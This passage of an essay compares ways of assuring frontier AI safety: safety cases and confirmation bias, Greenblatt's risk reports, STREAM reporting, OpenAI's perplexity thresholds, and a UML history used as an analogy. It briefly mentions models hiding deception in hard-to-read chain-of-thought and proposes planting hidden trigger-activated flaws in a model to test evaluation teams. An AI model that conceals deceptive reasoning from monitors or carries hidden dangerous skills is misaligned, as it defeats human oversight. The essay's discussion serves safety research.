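Haddon-Cave wanted better safety cases, but other critics think the method itself encourages the complacency he found. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, the engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to collect successful tests and years of uneventful flights. They are more likely to ask where the fuel goes when a tank overflows if their task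 is to find out how the aircraft could kill its crew.

In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised another part of her argument, that regulators may adopt the mindset of the company presenting the evidence when they ought to be its adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why, if this bias was such a big problem, it didn't badly affect the engineers who approve parts of civil aircraft designs on behalf of the US regulator. Another contributor agreed that the bias was real but thought it affected every kind of regulation.

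That last reply seems right, since someone working through a list of required activities can also look for signs that everything is fine. But the problem remains, because some ways of working probably encourage the bias more than others. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has made a related criticism. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development.

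Confirmation bias also makes claims harder to compare. A company whose staff looked for reassurance could easily have a more impressive safety case than one whose staff looked for problems. GSN has symbols for recording objections, but it doesn't require anyone to raise them. A process standard could, for example by having a separate team spend a month trying to show that the case is wrong.

Leveson's slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, support half of the argument for a shared process. Like Feakins and colleagues, Leveson complains that safety work starts too late, but she also complains that it focuses on compliance instead of building safety in. A process standard could make safety work start earlier but also make it focus more on compliance.

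In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York call the risk of confirmation bias credible, but reject the assumption that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also say that, in practice, engineers often lack skills and training, assessors may be less skilled than the people who wrote the safety case, and organisations have reported very little reuse of one another's argument patterns. They conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Habli also helped write the paper with Feakins, so one of the main advocates of stricter safety cases for AI accepts that nobody has properly tested the method.

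### The objections to fixing a process for frontier AI

Following a process doesn't show that the product is safe, as Wassyng and colleagues argued about infusion pumps. The same problem arises in food safety, where a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) requires businesses to identify where their food could become dangerous and control those points. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod safety case with the HACCP plan of a butcher linked to an outbreak of illness. The butcher had carried out the required exercise, at least on paper, but the plan claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed and left out bought-in products, whose mishandling caused the outbreak. The inspectors missed these problems.

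Supporters of a common process can accept this. They need only claim that a good process makes a safe model more likely and makes a developer's test results easier to interpret.

Britain's move away from detailed rules, partly because of accidents such as Piper Alpha, is a stronger objection to fixed designs than to a requirement to investigate. Many of the older rules concerned equipment and layout, such as the number of shafts in a mine. ISO 26262 requires a car maker to look for its own hazards, which is much closer to what Cullen wanted.

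The objection specific to AI is harder to answer, because no development process is yet known to produce a safe frontier model. Car makers have decades of experience to help them decide which methods suit level D, but AI developers have no similar record connecting, say, 200 hours of testing with a low chance of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. They also expect many of the quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI.

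Older industries have faced a milder version of this problem. Zonal hazard analysis looks for dangers that arise because parts are close together, such as fuel near a hot duct. According to the UK government's *AAPWG Paper 011*, many military aircraft entered service before zonal hazard analysis was established, which makes it difficult to show that such hazards are tolerable. A process standard from before then couldn't have required the technique, so a company could have followed every step without looking for these dangers.

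A standard could also keep poor practices in use. Suppose it required developers to look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Feakins and colleagues mention research on models whose reasoning is more effective but harder for people to follow. If developers adopted such models, the check would become much less useful, but they might keep doing it because the standard required it.

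A more general standard would avoid most of these problems. It could require every developer to keep a hazard log, consider risks before training and let outsiders check the work, while letting developers choose their own technical methods. Feakins and colleagues would probably prefer this approach, since they reject turning safety cases into hard rules but want industry standards for particular hazards.

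The drawback of general rules is that they make safety claims less comparable than detailed rules would. ASIL D is informative because it comes with detailed expectations. If a standard required only "an appropriate search for hazards", one developer could spend a year on the search and another a week. A reader would know that both had looked, and perhaps when, but not how hard. A more detailed standard would make the claims more comparable, but it would go out of date sooner.

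### What evidence would decide

Habli and colleagues propose studies that compare safety cases with alternatives. In their example, some teams would justify the safety of aircraft software with a GSN safety case, others with a detailed hazard log, and others with the documents specified in DO-178C. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see how well each team understood the ways its software could contribute to accidents. They would then count safety incidents caused by the software over five years of use.

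The paper suggests the results may depend on how new the technology is. More rigorous and clearer arguments might make little difference for ordinary wheel brakes but reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis without a pilot. If so, a careful argument may matter more for frontier AI than for a familiar product, and a detailed process copied from an older industry may help less.

Such studies would be expensive, and companies are unlikely to do the same work several times for an experiment. Habli and colleagues therefore expect case studies inside real projects to be more practical. Studying AI is also harder because catastrophes are too rare to count.

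A cheaper experiment would be to train a model with several hidden flaws, such as a dangerous skill that appears only after an unusual prompt, and give copies to a dozen teams. Half would follow a common process and half would choose their own. If the teams with the common process found more of the flaws and agreed more closely on the risk, that would be good evidence for standardising it. If those teams agreed closely but all missed the same flaws, the common process would have made their claims consistent without making them reliable.

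## The case for standardising claims and measurements instead

If developers followed a common process, readers would know how each one worked, but the developers could still make different claims and support them with different tests. The third view is that they should standardise the claims and tests themselves. Each developer could build its model however it liked and draw its argument in GSN, in CAE or not at all. But it would have to make the same claim as its competitors, accept the same threshold, and measure and report its evidence in the same way.

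For biological weapons, a standard like this might contain the following rules. The numbers are only illustrative.

| What the standard fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its safeguards switched off, the model gives novices no significant help with laboratory work |
| Threshold | "Significant" means a rise of 5 percentage points or more in their success rate |
| Measurement | 200 novices attempt the same five tasks in the same time, half of them with the model |
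| Report | Success rates in both groups, the version of the model, and every departure from the rules |

The third row is a process rule, since it specifies how to run a test, but it covers only a few weeks of testing, not the months of development before it. The choice of claim can still favour one method of development. A developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data might pass this test, while one that relied on a filter would probably fail, because the testers switch the filter off. The standard would need a second claim, about the model as the public uses it, to account for the filter.

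No single proposal contains all four rows. Some people want common rules for disclosing evidence, and others want common thresholds.

### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI companies should concentrate on publishing evidence about risk. A risk report, as he defines it, compiles what is known about the current and near-future level of catastrophic risk at a company. It would cover:

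- how well the company has kept its safety commitments
- incidents, such as security breaches, misbehaviour by models and mistakes that could matter more later
- what relevant employees think about the risks
- any risks that the company doesn't have enough evidence to rule out

The report should contain all the significant information an outsider would need to estimate the risk. The company wouldn't have to give its own estimate.

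Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case biases researchers, a version of the confirmation bias that Leveson described. If a model behaves well in 990 tests and strangely in ten, a researcher who has to argue that the model is safe needs a reason why the ten don't matter, and can usually think of one. A researcher compiling a risk report can describe the ten without having to dismiss them.

Greenblatt thinks commercial pressure makes this worse. A company very likely wouldn't stop if its staff failed to produce a good safety case, and it would want any safety case to make it look as good as possible. He accepts that a company could also play down its problems in a risk report, but he thinks it helps if the authors' stated task is to present the strongest arguments for and against there being a risk.

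He also doesn't expect companies to write serious safety cases about the dangers that worry him most, so readers would have to rely on the underlying evidence anyway. Because people disagree considerably about the risks from powerful AI, he thinks evidence is more useful to them than one company's argument. And he considers companies' safety policies so weak and vague that checking compliance with them isn't enough.

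Greenblatt himself raises an objection. With a safety case, the burden of proof is on the developer, so if there is little evidence either way, the developer has failed to show that its model is safe and should stop. With a risk report, the same lack of evidence could seem like permission to continue. Developers could exploit this by not looking for problems.

He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he predicts that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that hearing a safety case was poor wouldn't alarm anyone enough to make them act. He still wants developers to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe. They might also include a safety case in the risk report, alongside criticism of it.

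This answer depends heavily on who reads the safety case. The operator of an offshore platform can't run it until the regulator accepts the safety case, so a poor one has immediate consequences. A commenter on Greenblatt's post similarly says that the situation would look quite different if someone evaluated safety cases and could restrict a company's research. Greenblatt's prediction is more convincing for companies that publish safety cases voluntarily and decide for themselves what to do next.

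Greenblatt also wants outside experts with no financial ties to the company to review the report. They would see the redacted material and say publicly whether it included key evidence of risk. Ideally, the outside experts would write the report themselves. He would accept a delay before companies had to do all of this, perhaps until AI could make algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster. But he wants them to start trial versions immediately.

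His proposal would make companies only partly comparable, though that isn't his main aim. If companies don't have to state how high the risk is, readers have no claims to compare and must estimate each company's risk from the evidence. An expert with a month to spend on it might manage that, but most customers could not.

Companies could also cover different risks. Anthropic has since published a 104-page risk report, organised by type of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the report, finds some sections conspicuously missing and suggests adding one called "Risks Not Considered" to explain why the company left out any risk that another major developer covers. This would make the reports more comparable in form with little effort, since a sentence or two would sometimes be enough.

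### The reply from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk, because it draws on the team's work on hazards throughout development. Without that work, a safety case becomes the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticised. They think Greenblatt is repeating an old debate among safety engineers, intentionally or not, and that his criticism supports their complaint that AI researchers start safety cases too late.

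This answers part of the criticism. If a team has kept a hazard log since before training, it records the ten strange test results when they happen, which makes them harder to explain away in the week before release. But the reply doesn't address the commercial pressure. A company that intends to release its model regardless of its safety case has as much reason to write a flattering hazard log as a flattering safety case.

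Feakins and colleagues also overstate the disagreement. They describe Greenblatt as saying that safety cases aren't useful, although he would allow one inside a risk report. Both sides want developers to look for unfavourable evidence and keep it. They disagree about whether the main document should be an argument that cites the evidence or a body of evidence that might include an argument.

A possible compromise is to pair each safety case with a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested reviewing the two together. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave proposed that the ministry rename safety cases, so the rejection is little evidence of whether a second document arguing the opposite side would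 be useful.

### A standard for reporting biological and chemical tests

Greenblatt doesn't specify exactly what a company should say about each test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) address this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model has dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology. It focuses on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. The main things a developer should report under the standard are:

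| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Which dangerous ability the test measures, and whether a high or low score would settle anything |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who or what marked the answers, and where the answer key came from |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, and how the testers prompted it |
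| Performance | The score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, and which results would have changed its mind |

A reviewer scores a report by going through the criteria for each test and checking whether the developer has disclosed enough. The score therefore measures how fully the developer reported its tests, not how good the tests were or how dangerous the model is. A developer that fully described a poor test could score higher than one that said little about an excellent test.

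That makes STREAM an artifact standard, like ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, but it calls for much more specific facts. "We followed industry best practice" could fill the elicitation box in a general template, whereas a STREAM reviewer would want to know what the testers did.

In the earlier example, two developers' models scored 9 and 25 out of 40 on hacking exercises, each below the apprentices its developer had recruited. If a similar standard covered hacking, the developers' reports would show that they had used different exercises and recruited different apprentices. Readers would then know not to compare the scores. To make the scores comparable, the developers would also have to run the same test.

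### Who would write the common rules?

Late in 2026, OpenAI called for shared definitions of high-quality evidence. These would go further than STREAM, since developers would have to agree on what makes a test good as well as what to report about it. For example, they might agree that a low score counts as evidence only if the testers tried to train away the model's refusals. A standards body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could maintain the definitions as models change.

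The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has started on something more modest. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent, which it says it will develop with companies and other governments. AISI presents this as part of the Prime Minister's September commitment to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. It says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, so following the resulting best practice is voluntary for now, though it "could later inform formal technical standards".

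The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) introduces monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well. If so, a detailed standard for monitoring would be premature, but developers could already agree on how to report which techniques they had tried.

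Technical bodies also can't settle every row of the table at the start of this section. How much extra risk of a biological attack is acceptable is a political question. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the definition of harms and acceptable risks as a gap in UK policy, along with independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release. Without a common threshold, two companies could get the same result on the same test and reach opposite conclusions about whether their models were safe enough.

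### Perplexity as a common measure

The most specific proposal for a common measure came on 22 November from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would then agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had made specific progress in understanding and monitoring their models.

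A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, testers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

```
log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + ... + ln pN) / N
```

If a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity would be about 0.92. Its perplexity would be e<sup>0.92</sup>, or about 2.5, which means it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely options. A better model has a lower score. Testers have to use text that the model didn't see in training, because otherwise it could score well by having memorised the text.

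Pachocki published OpenAI's results on its main test set, which comes from the company's own code:

| Log-perplexity | What he associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model that began solving open mathematical problems |
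| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further major abilities, which he can't yet identify |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. That seems like a small gain for such a large change in ability. Pachocki argues that abilities emerge unpredictably as prediction improves, so developers should watch the general measure as well as tests for known dangers. Perplexity also stays useful for longer than most benchmarks, which soon become too easy.

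#### Comparing two developers' scores

Pachocki lists "difficulty of comparison across labs" first among the weaknesses of his proposal. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. A model trained mainly on code will probably do better on OpenAI's code than one trained mainly on novels, even if the two are equally capable in general. He hopes developers can find ways around this once they agree to be transparent.

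Models also divide text differently. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text and predict it equally well:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total over the text | 200 | 200 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Model B has the worse log-perplexity only because it uses fewer, longer tokens. Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes removes the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested using bits per byte for this reason.

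Suleyman also provided the first comparison between companies. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. He considers the two scores directly comparable because Microsoft divides text into tokens the same way as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to report results on the test set. But he calls this access "a special case" and says that developers will need other test sets. A shared test set would also need protection, since a developer that trained on its text could lower its score without improving its model.

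#### What the score misses

Perplexity is hard to compare, but a more serious weakness is that, as Pachocki acknowledges, it doesn't capture progress made after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason in steps before it answers. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through later training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

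A limit could also encourage developers to put more effort into the kinds of training that perplexity doesn't capture, so they could build more capable models while staying within the limit. This may be why OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations, although it hasn't specified which ones.

#### Where the proposal stands

OpenAI adopted the idea as a company position in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates the statement to 30 November. Altman and Brockman say developers should have to meet criteria focused on monitorability before they pass the first threshold. They also argue that common standards would protect cautious companies, since OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable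 models in September without knowing whether its competitors were following comparable standards.

The proposal doesn't yet contain an enforceable limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki gave no first limit or date. He suggested a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought as an example of the progress he wants. But he didn't say how anyone would measure that progress or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman's statement doesn't give a figure either.

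Microsoft has published a score, and Mowshowitz has urged Anthropic and Google to do the same. He thinks securities law may make this difficult for Anthropic until mid-December because the company recently went public. He adds that the first scores needn't be comparable between companies, since the trend within one company's models is already informative. That is a good reason to publish them, but customers could not use such scores to judge which company's model was safer.

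### Why a measurement still needs an argument

The main objection to this view is that a common measure doesn't explain why a result implies safety. Suppose every developer uses the same 40 hacking exercises, and a model passes if it solves fewer than 12. A model that solves nine passes, but its score alone doesn't show that the exercises resemble real attacks, that 12 is the right limit or that the model performed as well as it could. Developers are supposed to argue for those points in a safety case. If they stopped writing safety cases, they would be back to following a list of rules, such as a limit on a test score.

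Supporters can answer that the standard's writers should make the argument once, in public. They would explain why the exercises represent real attacks and why they chose 12, and state the conditions under which the reasoning holds. A developer would then only need to show that it had run the test properly and that its model met the conditions. Outside experts could examine one shared argument much more thoroughly than a separate one from every company.

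This is a good answer if the standard includes the argument, but DO-178C shows that an industry can rely for years on a standard that doesn't. Sharing an argument also means that if the exercises miss an important kind of attack, every developer's claim fails at once. A developer with an unusual model, such as one that runs for weeks with its own tools, might not meet the conditions and would then have to write its own argument.

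Ranking two models requires less argument than showing that either is safe. If one model solves nine exercises and another solves 30 under the same conditions, the first is probably less useful to an attacker, even if nobody knows what score would make a model dangerous. The inference becomes much weaker if the second model has good safeguards and anyone can download the first.

The objection applies most strongly to perplexity, since predicting code well is neither dangerous nor safe in itself. But Pachocki uses the score to decide when developers should stop until they can monitor their models better, not to prove that a model is safe. He also wants developers to agree on how to "red-team safety cases" for more capable models, meaning to search the arguments for flaws. The common measure would determine when a developer had to give others a safety argument, but it wouldn't replace that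 argument.

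## What happened when software modelling standardised the notation and not the process

The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard set of diagrams for describing software. A class diagram, for example, shows the kinds of object in a program and how they are related, and a state machine diagram shows how something responds to events. UML's creators fixed the symbols and many of the rules for using them, but deliberately left each company to decide how to develop its software. Engineers have used UML for almost 30 years, long enough to see whether a shared notation brings a shared meaning.

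### From a unified method to a unified language

In 1989 there were fewer than ten languages for modelling object-oriented software, software built from units that combine data with the operations on it. Five years later there were more than 50, according to Rational Software's *UML Summary* (1997). Most of them expressed the same ideas with slightly different symbols. The leading languages belonged to methods, which also set out what developers should do and in what order. The rivalry between these methods became known as the "method wars".

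Grady Booch and James Rumbaugh, who had each created a leading method, began merging the two at Rational in October 1994. They released a draft of their "Unified Method" a year later, and Ivar Jacobson then joined them with a third method. In 1996 they narrowed the project. Coleman, Ohnjec and colleagues (1997), in notes for a conference panel, say the Unified Method was "re-scoped to a notation" and renamed UML. Rational and 16 other companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, backed version 1.1 in September 1997. OMG, which later produced SACM, adopted it that November.

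Rational Software calls UML "intentionally process independent" and says "defining a standard process was not a goal". It gives two main reasons. Different kinds of work need different processes, so a process that suits a company making consumer software could be a disaster for one making flight-control software. There was also no consensus on which process to standardise. Both reasons resemble the arguments against standardising AI developers' processes.

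The lack of consensus probably mattered a great deal. OMG's *UML History FAQ* describes "major battles" between the inventors of methods and the companies selling tools, over processes as well as symbols. At a meeting in Silicon Valley in 1995, most of the leading figures agreed that users needed a standard metamodel and notation, so they standardised those.

The UML team considered process important. Rational Software says that a well-managed process often distinguishes highly productive projects from failures. It also admits that the team favoured a process in which developers build a system in repeated rounds, guided by descriptions of how people will use it. The team designed UML to support this process without requiring it. Rational's own version of the process, first called Objectory and later the Unified Process, stayed outside the standard. InformIT's *UML Explained*, a publisher's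 page for a textbook, describes UML as "technically process independent" but designed for this kind of process.

Users soon noticed the omission. *UML: Ready for prime time?* (Melewski, 2001), whose text predates OMG's adoption of UML, lists "its lack of process" among the common criticisms. Viktor Ohnjec, a consultant on the 1997 panel, thought UML was a fine notation but said his clients were eagerly waiting for its creators to suggest how to use it. Another panellist, John Artim, wanted a complete public example of a real system modelled in UML. He thought this was especially necessary because UML came without a method, so engineers had to decide how much detail to include.

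Rumbaugh, who was also on the panel, replied that UML's main advantage was the chance to end "petty wars" over minor differences. That was a reasonable aim, and UML largely achieved it. Engineers no longer had to learn new symbols whenever they changed employers, and toolmakers could concentrate on one language. In the terms used for safety cases, UML made designs much more comparable in form.

### One diagram read two ways

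UML's creators wanted to standardise meanings as well as symbols. Rational Software says engineers can exchange models without losing information only if their tools agree on the "format and meaning" of every relevant concept. But it also says users should be able to choose between interpretations of a concept when there is no clear consensus. The standard defines most meanings in ordinary English because its creators believed few people could read a more mathematical definition.

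OMG later used the term "semantic variation point" for a part of UML where the standard defines a symbol but deliberately leaves some of its meaning open. In a class diagram, for instance, a hollow diamond indicates a loose relationship between a whole and its parts, and OMG lets its precise meaning vary by field and modeller. One engineer might draw it between a hospital ward and its infusion pumps to mean that two wards can share a pump, while another might mean only that the ward keeps a list of its pumps.

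These differences can affect what a system does. Here is part of a state machine for a pump, written as text:

```
Ready      -- start  -->  Infusing
Infusing   -- finish -->  Ready
Infusing   -- alarm  -->  Stopped
```

Suppose the pump is infusing and its software is briefly busy when a "finish" signal arrives, followed a moment later by an "alarm" signal. UML's rules require the machine to handle one event at a time, but they don't specify which waiting event it handles first.

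| | Engineer A: in order of arrival | Engineer B: alarms first |
|---|---|---|
| First event handled | Finish | Alarm |
| Pump moves to | Ready | Stopped |
| Second event | Alarm, which the pump discards because no "alarm" arrow leaves Ready | Finish, which the pump discards because no "finish" arrow leaves Stopped |
| Result | A nurse can start the pump again | The pump stays off |

Both engineers have read the diagram correctly. If A's company builds the pump and B's company reviews the design, B might approve a pump that can lose an alarm.

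The same problem arises between closely related notations. *Understanding and Comparing Model-Based Specification Notations* (Niu, Atlee and Day, 2003) drew on a survey of eight notations, including three variants of the statecharts on which UML's state machines are based. Such notations can differ over which arrow takes priority. Suppose the state "Infusing" sits inside a larger state called "On", and opening the pump's door triggers one arrow from "Infusing" and another from "On". The pump might pause if the inner arrow takes priority, or switch off if the outer one does. Notations also differ over whether a machine accepts new input after every step or only when it has no more steps to take.

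Niu and colleagues argue that the usual ways of defining a notation don't help people find such differences. They propose a template that fixes the rules most notations share and leaves a blank for each rule that varies, so that readers can compare two notations by comparing how the blanks are filled. Safety case writers could borrow this idea. A GSN diagram might come with a short form stating, for example, whether "context" includes claims that the argument depends on or only background information.

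UML also lets users add their own meanings. A "profile" is a set of additions for a particular domain, mainly labels called stereotypes, plus extra data fields and constraints. Suppose two manufacturers each define a stereotype called "critical". One applies it to components whose failure could kill a patient, and the other to components whose failure would stop production. Both companies' diagrams would follow the rules of UML, but a reader would need each company's profile to understand the label. Rational Software warned that people would not understand or support extensions as widely as UML itself, and advised companies to define them only when necessary.

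Profiles can work well when a whole field shares one. OMG's *SACM UML profile* defines SACM's elements as stereotypes so that engineers can draw an assurance case with UML software. A shared profile makes the labels consistent, but the author still writes the claims.

Diagrams can also differ in what they leave out. *The Unified Modeling Language*, a reference page, notes that UML has no symbol for a "final" class, meaning one that nobody may extend with a more specialised version. A reader therefore can't tell from the diagram whether a class is final. Modellers may also hide other details. Kenn Hussey (2009), who took part in OMG's tests of modelling tools, wrote in an email that there were only conventions about what a diagram should show, and that "each tool seems to adopt its own".

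### Whether tools could read each other's models

OMG also created XMI, the exchange format that SACM uses. XMI was meant to let engineers draw a model in one tool and open it in another without losing anything, but it did not work as intended.

In practice, XMI left toolmakers with a lot of choices. The following two fragments, simplified here, could both record a class called "Pump":

```
<class name="Pump"/>

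<class>
  <name>Pump</name>
</class>
```

When two files record the same name in different ways, a person can see that they mean the same thing, but a program that expects one form may not find the name in the other. The blog Modeling Languages compared the files that four tools produced from the same diagram of a car rental system, and complained that each tool had its own version of the supposed standard, usually incompatible with what the others expected. Microsoft's *XMI as an interchange format* notes that the versions differed enough for some companies to offer translation between tools.

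Persson, Gustavsson and colleagues (2005), in *OSS tools in a heterogeneous environment for embedded systems modelling*, examined whether companies could use the XMI exchange format to combine open-source tools with their existing ones. They called the situation "disappointing" and suspected that both the standards and the toolmakers' interpretations of them were at fault. Lundell, Lings and colleagues (2006), members of the same group, found in *UML Model Interchange in Heterogeneous Tool Environments* that tools seemed to exchange models more successfully with XMI 2.0 than with earlier versions. They speculated that this was partly because more toolmakers had started building on Eclipse, a shared software platform. If so, some of the improvement came from using the same code rather than from a clearer standard.

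Many tools didn't implement the whole language either. Eichelberger, Eldogan and Schmid, in *A comprehensive survey of UML compliance in current modelling tools* (2009), assessed 68 tools against UML's own definition of compliance and judged only four acceptable. The test was strict, and a tool can be useful without supporting every kind of diagram. But customers who heard "we use a UML tool" learned little about which parts of the language the tool could handle.

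In December 2008, OMG's members began testing the exchange of models systematically. The Model Interchange Working Group's *Model Interchange Wiki* explains the procedure:

1. The group publishes a diagram and a reference file that represents it correctly.
2. Each toolmaker redraws the diagram in its own tool and exports the result as XMI.
3. A program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology checks whether the file is valid and compares it with the reference.
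4. Anyone can download a file that one tool produced and try to open it in another.

An early version of the test suite had 16 models and covered about 60% of UML, according to Modeling Languages. By the wiki's last update in 2016, the suite had 48 test cases covering about 94% of the element types in UML 2.4.1. Makers of six tools took part. The wiki provides the files but no overall pass rates, so it doesn't measure how well the tools performed.

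The Model Interchange Working Group also publicised a stricter format, canonical XMI, which allows only one correct way to write each model. This would solve the problem of the two "Pump" fragments. But according to the wiki, no tool could export canonical XMI directly, and it names only two that could import it. In *UML: Better Definition of Compliance*, a request in OMG's public list of issues, Chonoles calls the level of interchange "appalling". He wanted toolmakers to pass some of the group's tests before describing their products as conforming to UML. The list shows the request as still open.

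Even if tools had exchanged models perfectly, engineers could still have disagreed about what the models meant. If engineer A sent the pump diagram to engineer B and every arrow arrived intact, the two would still disagree about the alarm. SACM files have the same limit, because two people can receive an identical safety case and interpret it differently.

### What engineers did with UML

Many people have called UML the "lingua franca" of software engineering. Marian Petre tested that description in *UML in practice* (2013) by interviewing professional developers over two years. Her results cover 50 developers from 50 companies, mainly in Europe and North America, in fields including banking, aerospace, computer games and medical systems. She asked each of them whether they used UML, and then how they used it or why they didn't.

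| How the person used UML | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 35 |
| Informally, for parts of a design, while it was useful | 11 |
| To generate code automatically once the design had settled | 3 |
| After finishing the design, because a client or manager wanted it | 1 |
| Throughout development, with the whole organisation committed to it | 0 |

Most of the non-users had considered UML or tried it on a project or two, and decided it offered no advantage over their existing practices. Some complained that it was too complex, or that it described the software without the wider system around it. Others said the diagrams were hard to keep consistent with one another.

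The 11 informal users borrowed whatever they found useful from UML. Seven used class diagrams, six used sequence diagrams and only one used use case diagrams. Several changed the notation to suit the task. One person worked mostly with a whiteboard and a digital camera. This is a sensible way to design software, but someone who later sees a photograph of the whiteboard may not know which rules its author was following.

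Petre recounts that a speaker from IBM asked an audience of about 50 software professionals how many used UML, and about 47 raised their hands. The speaker took this as evidence that 47 people had adopted UML rigorously, but one audience member thought that about 45 of them were like him and only borrowed parts of it occasionally. If a survey asked AI developers whether they "use safety cases", a "yes" could easily be just as ambiguous.

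Some people produced UML only on demand. They designed the software in their own way and then had someone, usually a junior colleague, translate the result. One of them said a type of diagram was mainly for auditors and compliance documents. A safety case written that way would be the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticised.

Several people had also seen UML cause misunderstandings. One said that another company's use of UML was distorted beyond recognition. Two described projects in which clients asked for UML and then refused to approve the documents because they couldn't understand them.

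Yet UML helped some people communicate. One person used it to explain a system to another team when the two teams had to combine their software. Another found it especially helpful with international colleagues, because the diagrams helped those with less fluent English resolve ambiguities. In both cases people discussed the diagrams together, so they could notice when they had understood them differently and correct the mistake. That is much harder for someone who receives only the finished document.

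Petre doesn't claim that her sample represents all software engineers. She found people through contacts, mailing lists and social networks, and thinks that those with something to say about UML may have been slightly more likely to take part. The study relies mostly on what people said about their own work, although some provided examples of their diagrams and Petre observed some at work. Two experienced developers independently sorted a selection of the responses and put every one in the same category as she had. The study therefore gives good evidence of the different ways people use UML, but weaker evidence of how common each is.

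Earlier surveys, which Petre summarises, give some idea of how often the notation caused confusion:

- Grossman and colleagues surveyed 131 people involved with UML, of whom nearly 62% agreed that UML was specified too loosely and allowed misinterpretation.
- Nugroho and Chaudron surveyed 80 professionals who used UML. Of these, 29% said that models which were hard to understand led to problems in the software often or very often, and another 64% said this happened sometimes.
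- Dobing and Parsons surveyed 171 users, and 55% said that UML was at best moderately successful in helping them communicate with clients.

These surveys mostly asked people who had already chosen UML, so their complaints don't come from a general dislike of diagrams. But none of the surveys compared UML with another notation or with plain English, and English might have caused even more misunderstandings.

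Estimates of how many engineers use UML vary. Forward and Lethbridge found that 52% of 113 practitioners did, while BZ Research found that about a third of 226 developers did. Some of the difference may come from what people count as using it. Reggio, Leotta and Ricca surveyed 275 people for *Who Knows/Uses What of the UML* because many of UML's diagrams seemed to be rarely used or even unknown. Two engineers who both know UML could know few of the same diagram types.

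### The later repairs

OMG has since tried to deal with both the loose meanings and the missing process. In 2011 it published Foundational UML (fUML), which specifies how a computer should run models in a subset of UML. Two tools that follow fUML should usually get the same behaviour from the same model, but OMG had to leave out much of the language to achieve this. It didn't publish equivalent rules for state machines, such as the one for the pump, until 2019. Even fUML allows different ways of choosing between waiting events, although the default is first come, first served.

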